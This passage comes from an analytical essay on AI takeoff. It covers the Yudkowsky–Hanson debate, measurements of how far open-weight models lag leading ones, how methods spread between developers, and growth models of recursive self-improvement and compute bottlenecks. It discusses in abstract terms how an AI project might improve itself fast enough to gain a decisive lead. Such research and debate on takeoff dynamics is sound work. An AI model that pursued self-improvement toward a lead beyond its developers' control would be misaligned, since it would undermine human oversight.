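Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so a poor match between model and scaffold probably does not explain them. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The test covers models that were public in mid-2026, while METR's estimate includes later models that Anthropic had not released.

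Many other tests of AI research use tasks that a program can score, which makes them objective and easy to repeat. RE-Bench, for example, gives agents seven engineering problems from machine-learning research. In PostTrainBench, agents have a fixed time to improve small language models' scores on question-answering tests through further training.

Agents have done much better when they could improve a known score by trial and error. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using a weak model to train a stronger one. The Gödel machines' scaffold searches are the same kind of problem. Open-ended research has no such score to guide an agent when it has to choose its hypotheses, decide which evidence would answer the question or recognise that it should start again.

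### Why assisted research can speed up first

These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because researchers there can supply what the agents lack. Suppose a person spends ten weeks on a project, eight on engineering and two on choosing the question, judging the evidence and abandoning dead ends. If an agent does the engineering ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times as fast overall. If the agent does the whole project alone and makes poor choices in the non-engineering work, it produces a paper that nobody accepts. The agent would therefore fail a test of autonomy, even though researchers who use it would report a large productivity gain in a survey.

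According to Bot Mutiny, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life." Separately, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. Partly automating many tasks is enough to speed a company up, but an AI that develops its successor alone has to manage every essential task.

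The work that remains for people also limits the speed-up. If people must still do a share h of the original work at their old speed, the whole project can become at most 1/h times as fast, however quick the AI is:

| Share of the work left to people | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times |
| 5% | 20 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

Automating the last few percent of research tasks speeds up research far more than automating the first few. AI might take over tasks at a steady pace for years and bring moderate gains, then bring very large ones as the human share approaches zero. This is one way Yudkowsky's steep final stretch could follow a gradual beginning, and it means a twofold speed-up today is a poor guide to the speed-up at full automation. But the table leaves out the time experiments take, and waiting for chips could become the main limit long before human labor does.

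In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating in an intelligence explosion. He divides the feedback into three links: more capable models have to add research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort even if compute stays the same, and the added effort has to produce more capable models.

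Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. For the second link, a doubling of the pace rules out the view that a shortage of compute stops such gains almost at once, but the shortage could still limit them later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, in which case progress would slow if training compute stopped growing. He raised his estimate of the third link a little, because part of the recent progress seems to have come from research getting easier. The feedback factor k depends on all three links, so a large gain in labour does not put it above 1 if more labour adds little to the total effort. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the material that Anthropic removed includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

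### The company as the unit of takeoff

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. At Anthropic, this self consists of employees, models and chips. Employees choose the aims, Claude writes most of the code, and the chips run the experiments. The company then trains a new Claude, which takes over part of the work on the next model.

At an AI company, part of what does the thinking changes with every new model, whereas Engelbart's better tools left his team's brains unchanged. But Claude still does not redesign itself as Yudkowsky's imagined AI would. People decide what to train and whether the result is good enough to use. METR measured a doubling of the pace over a year, while Yudkowsky's definition of foom involved weeks or hours.

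An AI company also differs from the trading economy that Hanson described. Its employees and models share code and results without buying them from each other, and many of the results stay inside the company. It can use a new model in its own research before any customer has access. Some of METR's evidence came from such models, so there is already a gap between what the company uses and what it sells. An assessment of Anthropic alone cannot show how large the gaps between rival companies are, because its competitors may have sped up just as much.

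The closest match to Anthropic in the 2008 debate is Hanson's imaginary company UberTool. Like UberTool, Anthropic uses its own tools to make better ones and keeps many of the results to itself, but it does not stay hidden until it can dominate other industries. It relies on suppliers for chips and on customers and investors for the money to pay for them. Selling access to its models brings in some of that money, but also gives competitors a tool for their research and output on which to train their own models.

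## Observation of how improvements spread between developers

In 2023, the LessWrong review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the debaters' predictions on points where strong evidence had since emerged. On each point, the reviewer asked whose followers would have been less surprised by what happened. Hanson did slightly better overall, and he won the three points closest to the dispute over locality.

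| Yudkowsky's position | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|
| AIs will not easily exchange cognitive content | Hanson was right |
| Improvements in one AI project will not help others much | Hanson was right |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson was right |
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky was right |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky looks right so far |
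| Human knowledge matters little, given the right architecture | Hard to call, leaning towards Hanson |
| A few deep insights will be enough for human-level AI | Depends on how one reads the prediction |

The reviewer's main example of an improvement that spreads was the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A better Transformer would also help with speech recognition and image analysis, so one project's advance would help many others. A commenter objected that this seemed to misread Yudkowsky, who had been writing about an AI that changes its own code and then tries to sell the change to an AI with different code, whereas people who publish a better network design are sharing something more general. But Yudkowsky's firmest statement, that self-improvements would "definitely stay put", was conditional on takeoff happening in a world like that of 2008,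 where every project's architecture was incompatible with the others. Commercial AI has since converged on one family of designs, so the condition no longer holds.

Computing power matters because an AI that needs only a new idea could take off in a basement, while one that needs more hardware has to buy, rent or steal it, which takes time and is easier to notice. Yudkowsky had roughly estimated that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. But according to the reviewer, the computing power used for training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. At that rate, it grew about 65,000-fold over the eight years.

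Some commenters gave Yudkowsky more credit. One compared sending today's chips back to 2008 with sending back only the research papers, and thought that people with the papers would have got a long way on the hardware they had. Another pointed out that a trained model can run on a laptop even if training it took a data centre. Someone replied that the models that fit on a laptop were much weaker than the best ones and could not learn there. The thought experiment can't be tested, but every leading model so far has needed both the ideas and a great deal of hardware.

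Yudkowsky was most clearly right about Cyc. It had grown to about 25 million hand-entered axioms, and leading AI systems needed none of them. Hanson had also expected AIs to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models could use ordinary writing first. By 2011, he acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. Cyc's failure also weakens part of his case for distributed takeoff, because Cyc was his main example of knowledge that AI projects would import from each other, and they instead got that knowledge from the same public text.

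Readers still disagree about most of the scores. In a later assessment of the review, one reader compared such predictions to astrology because people were still arguing, after the outcome was known, about whether they had come true.

### Whether language models can exchange what they know

The verdict on cognitive content drew the strongest objections. One of the review's examples was averaging the weights of two image generators. One commenter had expected the verdict to favor Yudkowsky, because exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed close to impossible, except by training one on the other's output. Another also sided with Yudkowsky, because developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything from the old ones. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky's view would predict this, while Hanson's would make it very surprising.

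A commenter, cfoster0, answered that averaging also works for other image models and for language models, provided that the models share their starting weights and the early part of their training. This requirement makes sense because a network's units have no fixed order, so swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the network's behavior. Two networks trained separately may therefore do similar work with units in different positions, and averaging them would mix unrelated units. Networks that share a start and early training still have most of their units in matching positions.

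The objector replied that this requirement would rule out the vast majority of large language models, and cfoster0 agreed that it would for averaging, but pointed to other methods, including trained connections that let one network use another's internal states. Hobbyists were also transferring behaviour from OpenAI's GPT-4 to versions of Meta's LLaMA by training them on examples that GPT-4 wrote.

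Another participant expected progress within two or three years in transferring knowledge between language models. This participant thought people had hardly tried to join them because most models had been trained on the same text and had little new to add to each other. Some later work supports the idea that separately trained networks can learn from each other. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* reports that ordinary distillation has shortcomings for adding one trained model's knowledge to another without making the second worse at what it already does. A modified method, which divides up the training data, succeeded for nearly all the pairs of models tested, even when the teacher was the weaker model. The models were image classifiers, however, and the student still had to be trained.

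Direct exchange of internal states has proved harder. A mapping can translate one language model's internal states into another's quite accurately and still help the second model no more than a plain English message would. The commenters therefore have the better case on exchange between weights, though the reviewer has the better case on exchange through text.

The need to retrain from scratch is weaker evidence for a local takeoff than the commenter suggested. When a company changes its network design, it usually has to retrain its own model too, so the knowledge in its old weights gives it no direct advantage over a rival. Its data, training code and experience carry over to the next model, but they can also help a rival if the company publishes them or they leak.

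### What the debaters have said about later systems

Yudkowsky maintains that history has supported him more than Hanson. In an exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quoted in the 2023 review, he said Hanson had not expected anything like GPT-3 to exist. By his account, Hanson thought an AI would need separate training for many domains, while GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued it would. The reviewer searched the debate for this prediction and found no clear statement of it. The closest passage compares a narrow biologist AI to an economy that makes only toasters, but the prediction there is about breadth, not a simple design.

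Yudkowsky told Ngo that many recent results had come from using far more computing power than anyone did in 2008. He thought that powerful AI, if it arrived soon, would probably come the same way. But he attributed this to the limits of human researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science. If he is right, an AI that was much better at research might manage with far less hardware. The growth in computing power since 2012 cannot rule that out, because people did most of the research.

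*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, describes current AIs as grown rather than crafted, because engineers understand the training procedure but not the weights it produces. In 2008, Yudkowsky had expected AI to be written by hand. The book calls for international limits on large collections of advanced chips and an end to the publication of more efficient AI techniques. Ending publication would make little sense if other projects could not use the published techniques.

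Hanson has kept to a forecast about the whole economy. In a recap of his position quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that if past trends continue, a transition lasting roughly a decade is likely sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. He argued that past growth was steady because a typical innovation is small compared with the world economy, which is also why he doubts that one project could speed up everyone else's growth or far outpace it. According to Astral Codex Ten, his position is less relevant than in 2008 because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. But his arguments about common standards and leaks apply to either technology, and measurements of the gaps between developers test them more directly than the debaters' opinions do.

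### How far the followers are behind

The most systematic measurements compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines the gap for a model released on date D with score S as:

gap = D − T

Here T is the earliest date by which any closed model had scored at least S. In June 2026, the best example was GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI, which scored 51 on an index of difficult benchmarks. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By then, however, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60.

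Epoch AI makes the same kind of comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds separate results for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a cyber estimate from the UK government's AI safety institute. *How far behind are open models?* draws on about 110 results from 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

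| Measurement | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch index, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, UK institute, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, Epoch, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

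The difference between public and private benchmark results suggests that some followers are further behind than their public scores indicate. A developer can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train on its questions, so the private results are probably the better guide to general ability. With so few benchmarks, though, the choice of subjects could also explain part of the difference.

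There is no clear trend in how far open models lag behind. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Epoch's figure for the lag rose from three months to four, and the average difference in score rose from about 7 points to 8. But Semafor reports that the followers were gaining ground in cyber capabilities. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the stir it caused. They consider the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 able to do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's business grow.

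These lags don't measure the distance between the leader and its closest rival, because that rival may also sell a closed model. They also don't show how the followers caught up, because copying a method, training on a competitor's output and making the same discovery independently would all shorten the gap.

Open weights are also a form of sharing. A company that downloads an open-weight model gets everything the model has learned and can train it further. Yudkowsky's barrier to trading cognitive content applies to moving a skill between different minds, which requires translating it from one to the other. It does little to prevent a developer from adopting a whole published model, and the table suggests that such a model is usually less than a year behind the best.

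### How a new method reaches rivals

Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, is a useful case because OpenAI, the first company to sell it, kept the details secret. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024 without explaining how to reproduce the training. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, which made distillation harder. DeepSeek previewed a similar model about ten weeks later, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1 with the weights and a paper on its training method. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could also reason at length, followed on 24 February.

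The secrecy therefore gave OpenAI a lead of between ten weeks and five and a half months over these two rivals. That lead may not reflect how long it takes to copy a method, since the rivals could already have been working on something similar. Still, o1's performance showed them that the approach worked, and a company that knows this can commit people and chips to it with much less risk.

Coding agents spread at a similar speed. Anthropic previewed Claude Code, an agent that works from a programmer's command line, on the day it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI released a similar agent seven weeks after that preview, and Google released one four months after it. Both OpenAI and Google published their scaffolds' source code. Independent programmers had already built such tools, so the large companies were partly adopting a public design. The spread between companies fits the experiments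 in which scaffolds found with one model also improved the performance of other models.

These methods spread most visibly through publication. Once DeepSeek had described R1's training, other groups could try it on their own models without first working out what OpenAI had done. Unusually, the company that made the method easy to copy was not the first to sell it. In a field with several capable developers, a method stays secret only if all of them keep it secret, and a follower may gain more than the leader from publishing it.

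Distillation was the second route, and DeepSeek measured its effect in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of R1. The resulting model solved an average of 72.6% of the problems on a demanding American mathematics contest, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model at length by trial and error. Training on a better model's worked answers was therefore more effective than repeating the trial and error, even though the two models came from different companies. However, DeepSeek controlled R1 and could use its full reasoning, while a competitor that sees only the final answers has less to learn from.

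Researchers also carry methods with them when they change companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2025 Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI, including some who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor, although the law still protects trade secrets. Researchers who move also know which experiments failed, and published papers rarely include much about failures. This effect is hard to estimate because outsiders cannot tell which of a company's ideas came from new employees.

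Publication, distillation and hiring all spread work that people have largely directed. They would spread an AI's own discoveries in the same way only if people or other models could still learn from those discoveries, and if the discoveries did not come much faster than rivals could absorb them.

### Two refutations of one hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in the theory of computation. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Faster methods than checking every combination were already known, but the hypothesis held that the time required must still grow exponentially, as 2 raised to some fixed fraction of n. Both companies found algorithms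 that run in time 2^o(n), where o(n) grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its refutation, with a proof checked by computer in Lean, on 26 October. Anthropic's model therefore could not have learned the main idea from OpenAI's release, which came ten days later.

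The coincidence shows that two companies had systems of similar ability on at least one extremely hard problem, but not that the systems had shared any self-improvements. Both systems had learned from much the same mathematical literature, and their developers use related network designs and training methods, so they could have solved the problem at about the same time independently. Both companies were also testing their models on famous open problems, which makes a coincidence more likely than if each had chosen problems at random.

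For the question of locality, though, independent discovery can have the same effect as sharing. A project gains no lasting lead from an advance that its rival makes at nearly the same time, even if the two shared nothing. Once the result was public, researchers shared simpler proofs within days, according to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). But a mathematical proof is unusually easy to pass on because it has to be complete before anyone will accept it, whereas a company can use a better training method for years without explaining it to anyone.

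### What stays with a few developers

The strongest public models at the end of 2026 come from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Several Chinese developers, along with Mistral in France and Nvidia in the United States, release models whose weights anyone can download. The field is larger than the single basement project imagined in the 2008 debate, but far smaller than the many projects in Yudkowsky's distributed scenario. If two of the three leaders stopped competing, the closest follower might be half a year behind instead of a few weeks.

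One reason for the small number is the cost of computing power. Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't show how much capacity each country or company has in total. But if Chinese developers have much less computing power and still release models within months of the leaders, concentrated hardware has not so far been enough to produce a runaway lead. In that case, either good methods have spread to Chinese developers or they have found their own equivalents.

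Companies trade hardware, unlike secret methods. A developer can rent a data centre, and a chipmaker sells to competing customers. Hanson expected this kind of trade. Computing power could still favour a local takeoff if one project's AI began to improve quickly and the project already had, or could soon get, the chips to run many more copies of it.

Developers also commonly keep details of training secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's architecture, training data and computing power out of the technical report, citing competition as well as safety. More recently, Anthropic removed material from METR's report. Developers still publish a good deal, and DeepSeek's release of R1 had a large effect, but outsiders do not know what share of the important methods they have seen.

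The leading companies also use models that nobody outside has. An internal Claude model worked on 3-SAT, and unreleased models supplied part of METR's evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Comparisons of release dates miss this advantage. If the closed developer holds its model back for h_closed months after reaching a given level, and the open-weight developer holds back its own for h_open, then:

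lag in ability = lag in release dates + h_closed − h_open

If, for illustration, a closed model was held for three months before release and an open-weight model for one, a four-month lag between their releases would mean a real lag of six months. More secrecy could therefore widen the real lag without changing the published measurements. The extra months matter most if the company uses the unreleased model to build the next one, as UberTool would have done.

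### How these facts compare with the 2013 scenarios

In 2013, Yudkowsky described two extreme cases, one with the features of a local takeoff and the other with those of a distributed or "global" takeoff. The developers of 2026 have features of both.

| Observation | Matching feature in 2013 | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Most language models have related designs | Successful methods have displaced most alternatives | Distributed |
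| Separately trained models cannot easily combine their weights | Projects trade very little learned content | Local |
| Developers distil rivals' outputs and adopt open-weight models | AIs exchange content | Distributed |
| Reasoning training and coding agents reached rivals within months | Those who fall behind catch up easily | Distributed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the same hypothesis in one month | When one project has solved 90% of a problem, another has solved 88% | Distributed |
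| Three companies have the strongest public models | There are few leading projects | Local |
| Companies withhold training methods and evidence about their progress | Leading projects keep most research to themselves | Local |
| Companies use stronger models internally before selling them | A project uses its own advances first | Local |
| Companies sell access to most of their models | Selling a discovery earns more than using it alone | Distributed |

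The rows on the similarity of designs and the speed of catching up deserve more weight than the row on the double refutation, because they rest on many models over several years and the double refutation is one event. The two rows about learned content support opposite conclusions because they describe different routes. Weights are hard to combine, but text and complete models are easy to pass on, and the easy routes matter more for a rival that wants to catch up. Selling access fits the distributed scenario less well than it may appear, since a customer can use a discovery without learning how to make it.

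The features that concern what could spread between developers mostly match the distributed case, while those that concern what companies choose to release mostly match the local one. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge and that commercial developers would find much of each other's work usable. He was less right that developers who kept their work to themselves would lose, because the leading companies keep many of their methods secret and have stayed ahead for years, although their lead is only a matter of months.

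A lag of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If the leader improves twice as fast and the follower stays four months behind, the difference in ability between them doubles, although a chart of release dates shows no change. In Yudkowsky's extreme local case, the gap in ability is enormous even when a rival is only seven days behind. A lag that keeps the field competitive in 2026 could therefore be decisive later if one company's AI began to speed up its own development much more than it does now.

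## Growth models of leads and spillovers

How far a leader pulls ahead depends on how fast it improves compared with how fast its improvements spread to others. Self-improvement experiments give evidence about the first rate and cross-model transfer experiments about the second, so neither can settle the dispute alone.

### The reactor and the feedback factor

Yudkowsky illustrated the feedback factor k with the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each pull the neutron level rose and then levelled off, because k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to, was still below one. The last pull brought k to 1.0006. The level then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

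If one unit of improvement leads to k further units, and each of those leads to k more, the total is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 units at k = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, and it has no limit at 1. A small increase in k therefore raises the total much more when k is already close to 1. At the crude estimate of k = 0.37 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, feedback multiplies the direct gains by only 1.6. But k could still rise, as it did in Fermi's pile, where the reaction levelled off after every pull of the control rod except the last.

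How fast a reaction grows depends on delays as well as on k. About 0.6% of the neutrons in the pile emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products, and without them k was only 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds. AI development also has both fast and slow steps. A scaffold edit takes effect at once, but a new base model takes months to train and a new chip factory takes years to build. Yudkowsky's explosion requires a k well above 1 from the fast routes, such as an AI rewriting its own software or acquiring existing computers.

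Yudkowsky contrasted this with two milder cases. In the "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work. If the gain is the base-10 logarithm of the work, 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 3, and reinvesting that gain raises the result only to 3.001. In the "combustion", k is barely above 1, as in the world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the total. He attributed this view roughly to Hanson.

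k also measures different things for one AI and for a whole economy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of improvement leads to 0.4 further units in the same project and 0.1 in every other project. A project on its own has a k of 0.4 and soon stalls. With seven such projects, each unit leads to 0.4 + 6 × 0.1 = 1 further unit in total, so the field sustains its own progress although no project could do so alone. This is a distributed takeoff. A local takeoff requires the effect within one project to reach 1 by itself, and an experiment on one isolated system measures only that effect.

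### A leader and a follower

Another invented example shows how growth and spread combine. A leader's capability L grows by a fraction g₁ in each period. A follower's capability F grows by g₂ through its own work, and the follower also closes a fraction s of the gap by copying, buying or imitating what the leader has done:

Lₜ₊₁ = (1 + g₁) Lₜ

Fₜ₊₁ = (1 + g₂) Fₜ + s (Lₜ − Fₜ)

The follower's total growth rate is g₂ + s(L/F − 1), so it grows faster when it is further behind and has more to copy. The ratio between the two stops changing when this rate equals g₁:

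L/F = 1 + (g₁ − g₂) / s

If the leader grows by 10% per period, the follower by 5%, and s is 0.1, the leader ends up 1.5 times as capable as the follower and stays there. Without spillover, the ratio grows by nearly 5% per period and keeps doubling about every 15 periods, without limit.

| Share of the gap closed per period (s) | Final ratio, growth of 10% and 5% | Final ratio, growth of 100% and 50% |
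|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 3.5 | 26 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

Both developers grow ten times as fast in the last column as in the middle one. To keep the ratio at 1.5, spillover would have to become ten times as fast too. If the two developers grow equally fast by their own efforts, any spillover eventually removes the leader's head start. If the leader's growth rate keeps rising, the ratio never settles at a fixed value.

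The transfer ratios from the scaffold experiments set an upper limit on s. If the ratio is 0.4, copying an edit can close at most 40% of the gap the edit opened. Secrecy or delay lowers s further.

### What a lag in months amounts to

Comparisons of AI developers usually give leads in months. If the leader's capability doubles every d months, and the follower reaches each level m months later, then:

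L/F = 2^(m/d)

If a rival stays six months behind, the leader is 1.4 times as capable when capability doubles yearly, 8 times when it doubles every two months, and 64 times when it doubles monthly. The rival in Yudkowsky's example is only seven days behind, and would be 1% weaker if capability doubled yearly. For a seven-day lead to make the leader more than 100 times as capable, capability would have to double about once a day.

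If a follower stays a fixed time behind the leader, halving the doubling time squares the factor by which the leader is ahead. The best open-weight models recently trailed the leading models by about four months on Epoch AI's index. With a doubling time of one year, that lag would put the leader ahead by a factor of 1.26. If everyone's pace doubled, as METR estimated that Anthropic's had, the same lag would mean a factor of 1.6.

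A follower's lag can shrink while the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows. A chart of release dates would then show the follower catching up. In the table above, a follower with s = 0.1 is 4.3 periods behind when the leader grows by 10% per period and 2.6 periods behind when the leader grows by 100%, but the leader is 1.5 times as capable in the first case and 6 times as capable in the second.

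### Returns to software research

Researchers published several models in 2025 and 2026 to examine whether growth could speed up that much. The models usually hold hardware fixed to test whether AI could accelerate its own progress by improving software alone. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count scaffolds as software, along with network designs, training methods and data. Their key parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Software doubles when the same hardware can do twice as much useful thinking.

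They explain the threshold with the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair needs three months, so progress is slowing. If it takes only three, they need a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last. At r = 1, each doubling takes exactly twice as much.

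Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 0.7 it takes 35% longer, and at r = 3 it takes 37% less time. If the first doubling takes a month and r stays at 3, all later doublings together take another 1.7 months. That cannot happen, because r must fall as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

An r below 1 is less restrictive than a k below 1 because it puts no ceiling on total improvement, although each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, software would become about 30 times better in the first year.

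To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown:

| What the estimate covers | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| AI software overall, Eth and Davidson | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Efficiency of running AI, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 |

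Eth and Davidson's range is a judgement. They raised the figures from individual fields because those figures leave out gains from scaffolds and new capabilities, each of which might double r. The underlying data are weak. The vision estimate, for example, measures research effort by the number of people publishing in the field. It also covers the compute needed to train models, whereas an explosion depends more directly on the compute needed to run them.

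In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the returns for efficiency and capability must both exceed 1. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people determine how fast research goes. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks.

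He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio, the return for efficiency, is 1.07. At that return, each doubling takes 96% as long as the last, which is close to steady growth. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The results depend heavily on the growth rate of efficiency, for which his four sources give estimates from 0.09 to 1.17 a year.

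In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much each model contributes to making the next one, a quantity close to Yudkowsky's k. By their rough calculation, progress would accelerate without more people or chips if each extra point on the Epoch index raised research effort by 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is 9% per point, or about 60% of the threshold, and the engineers probably overestimated the effect. To reach 15%, they would have had to report a roughly ninefold gain. Cotra's later, very uncertain guess of a tenfold gain in research labour is close to that, but labour is only one part of research effort.

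The team also expects the effect per point to rise as models improve, so a result below the threshold in 2026 doesn't rule out an explosion soon after. Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a lasting explosion, either. If training has two stages that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, those improvements can at most halve the total computing needed. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short-lived episode a growth spurt. It would give the leader a temporary advantage, which spillover would then reduce.

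### Compute as a bottleneck

The main objection to a software explosion is that a million AI researchers with the same chips might mostly wait for the results of their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the objection with a standard formula from economics:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K the computing power for research and L the research labour, with today's value of each set to 1. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace computing. If ρ is negative, even unlimited labour can raise the pace only to 2^(−1/ρ) times today's:

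| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up with fixed computing power |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | About 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Forethought thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. The estimates also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments.

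A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that greater efficiency doesn't let developers run more of those. Forethought replies that developers have been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. It estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a software explosion, which it defines as a gain equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute in less than a year, without more hardware.

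Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the bottleneck directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got contradictory results. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing as the price of computing fell relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labour can readily replace computing and close to 0 if it cannot replace it at all. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0, when they allowed for the growing size of the experiments that researchers need. They had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing.

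A less extreme bottleneck could still prevent an explosion. In Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, computing accounts for about two thirds of research input, so extra labour alone brings only a third of the full return, which puts r below 1. The article proposes giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets to measure how much their progress depends on computing.

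If computing power is the bottleneck, a lead depends more on chips than on self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which a company earns more money from better models, buys more computing power with it, and uses that to build even better models. This could widen one company's lead without a software explosion, although investors could also finance a rival's chips.

Forethought also suggests that developers might get around the bottleneck by using scaffolds or model-generated data. Scaffold searches can take little compute, but their gains mostly shrank within a few rounds, so low-compute experiments may not be enough to sustain progress.

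### How returns affect a rival's delay

These models treat AI progress as a single process and leave out competition, but r has consequences for locality. Suppose that a leader automates its research and doubles its software in the first month. A rival with the same hardware reaches the same starting point four months later, having learned nothing from the leader in between. If r stays constant, the formula for doubling times gives the following leads:

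| r | Leader's advantage when the rival starts | Advantage eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 1.07 | 20 times | About 140 times |
| 3 | No limit (reached after 2.7 months) | No limit |

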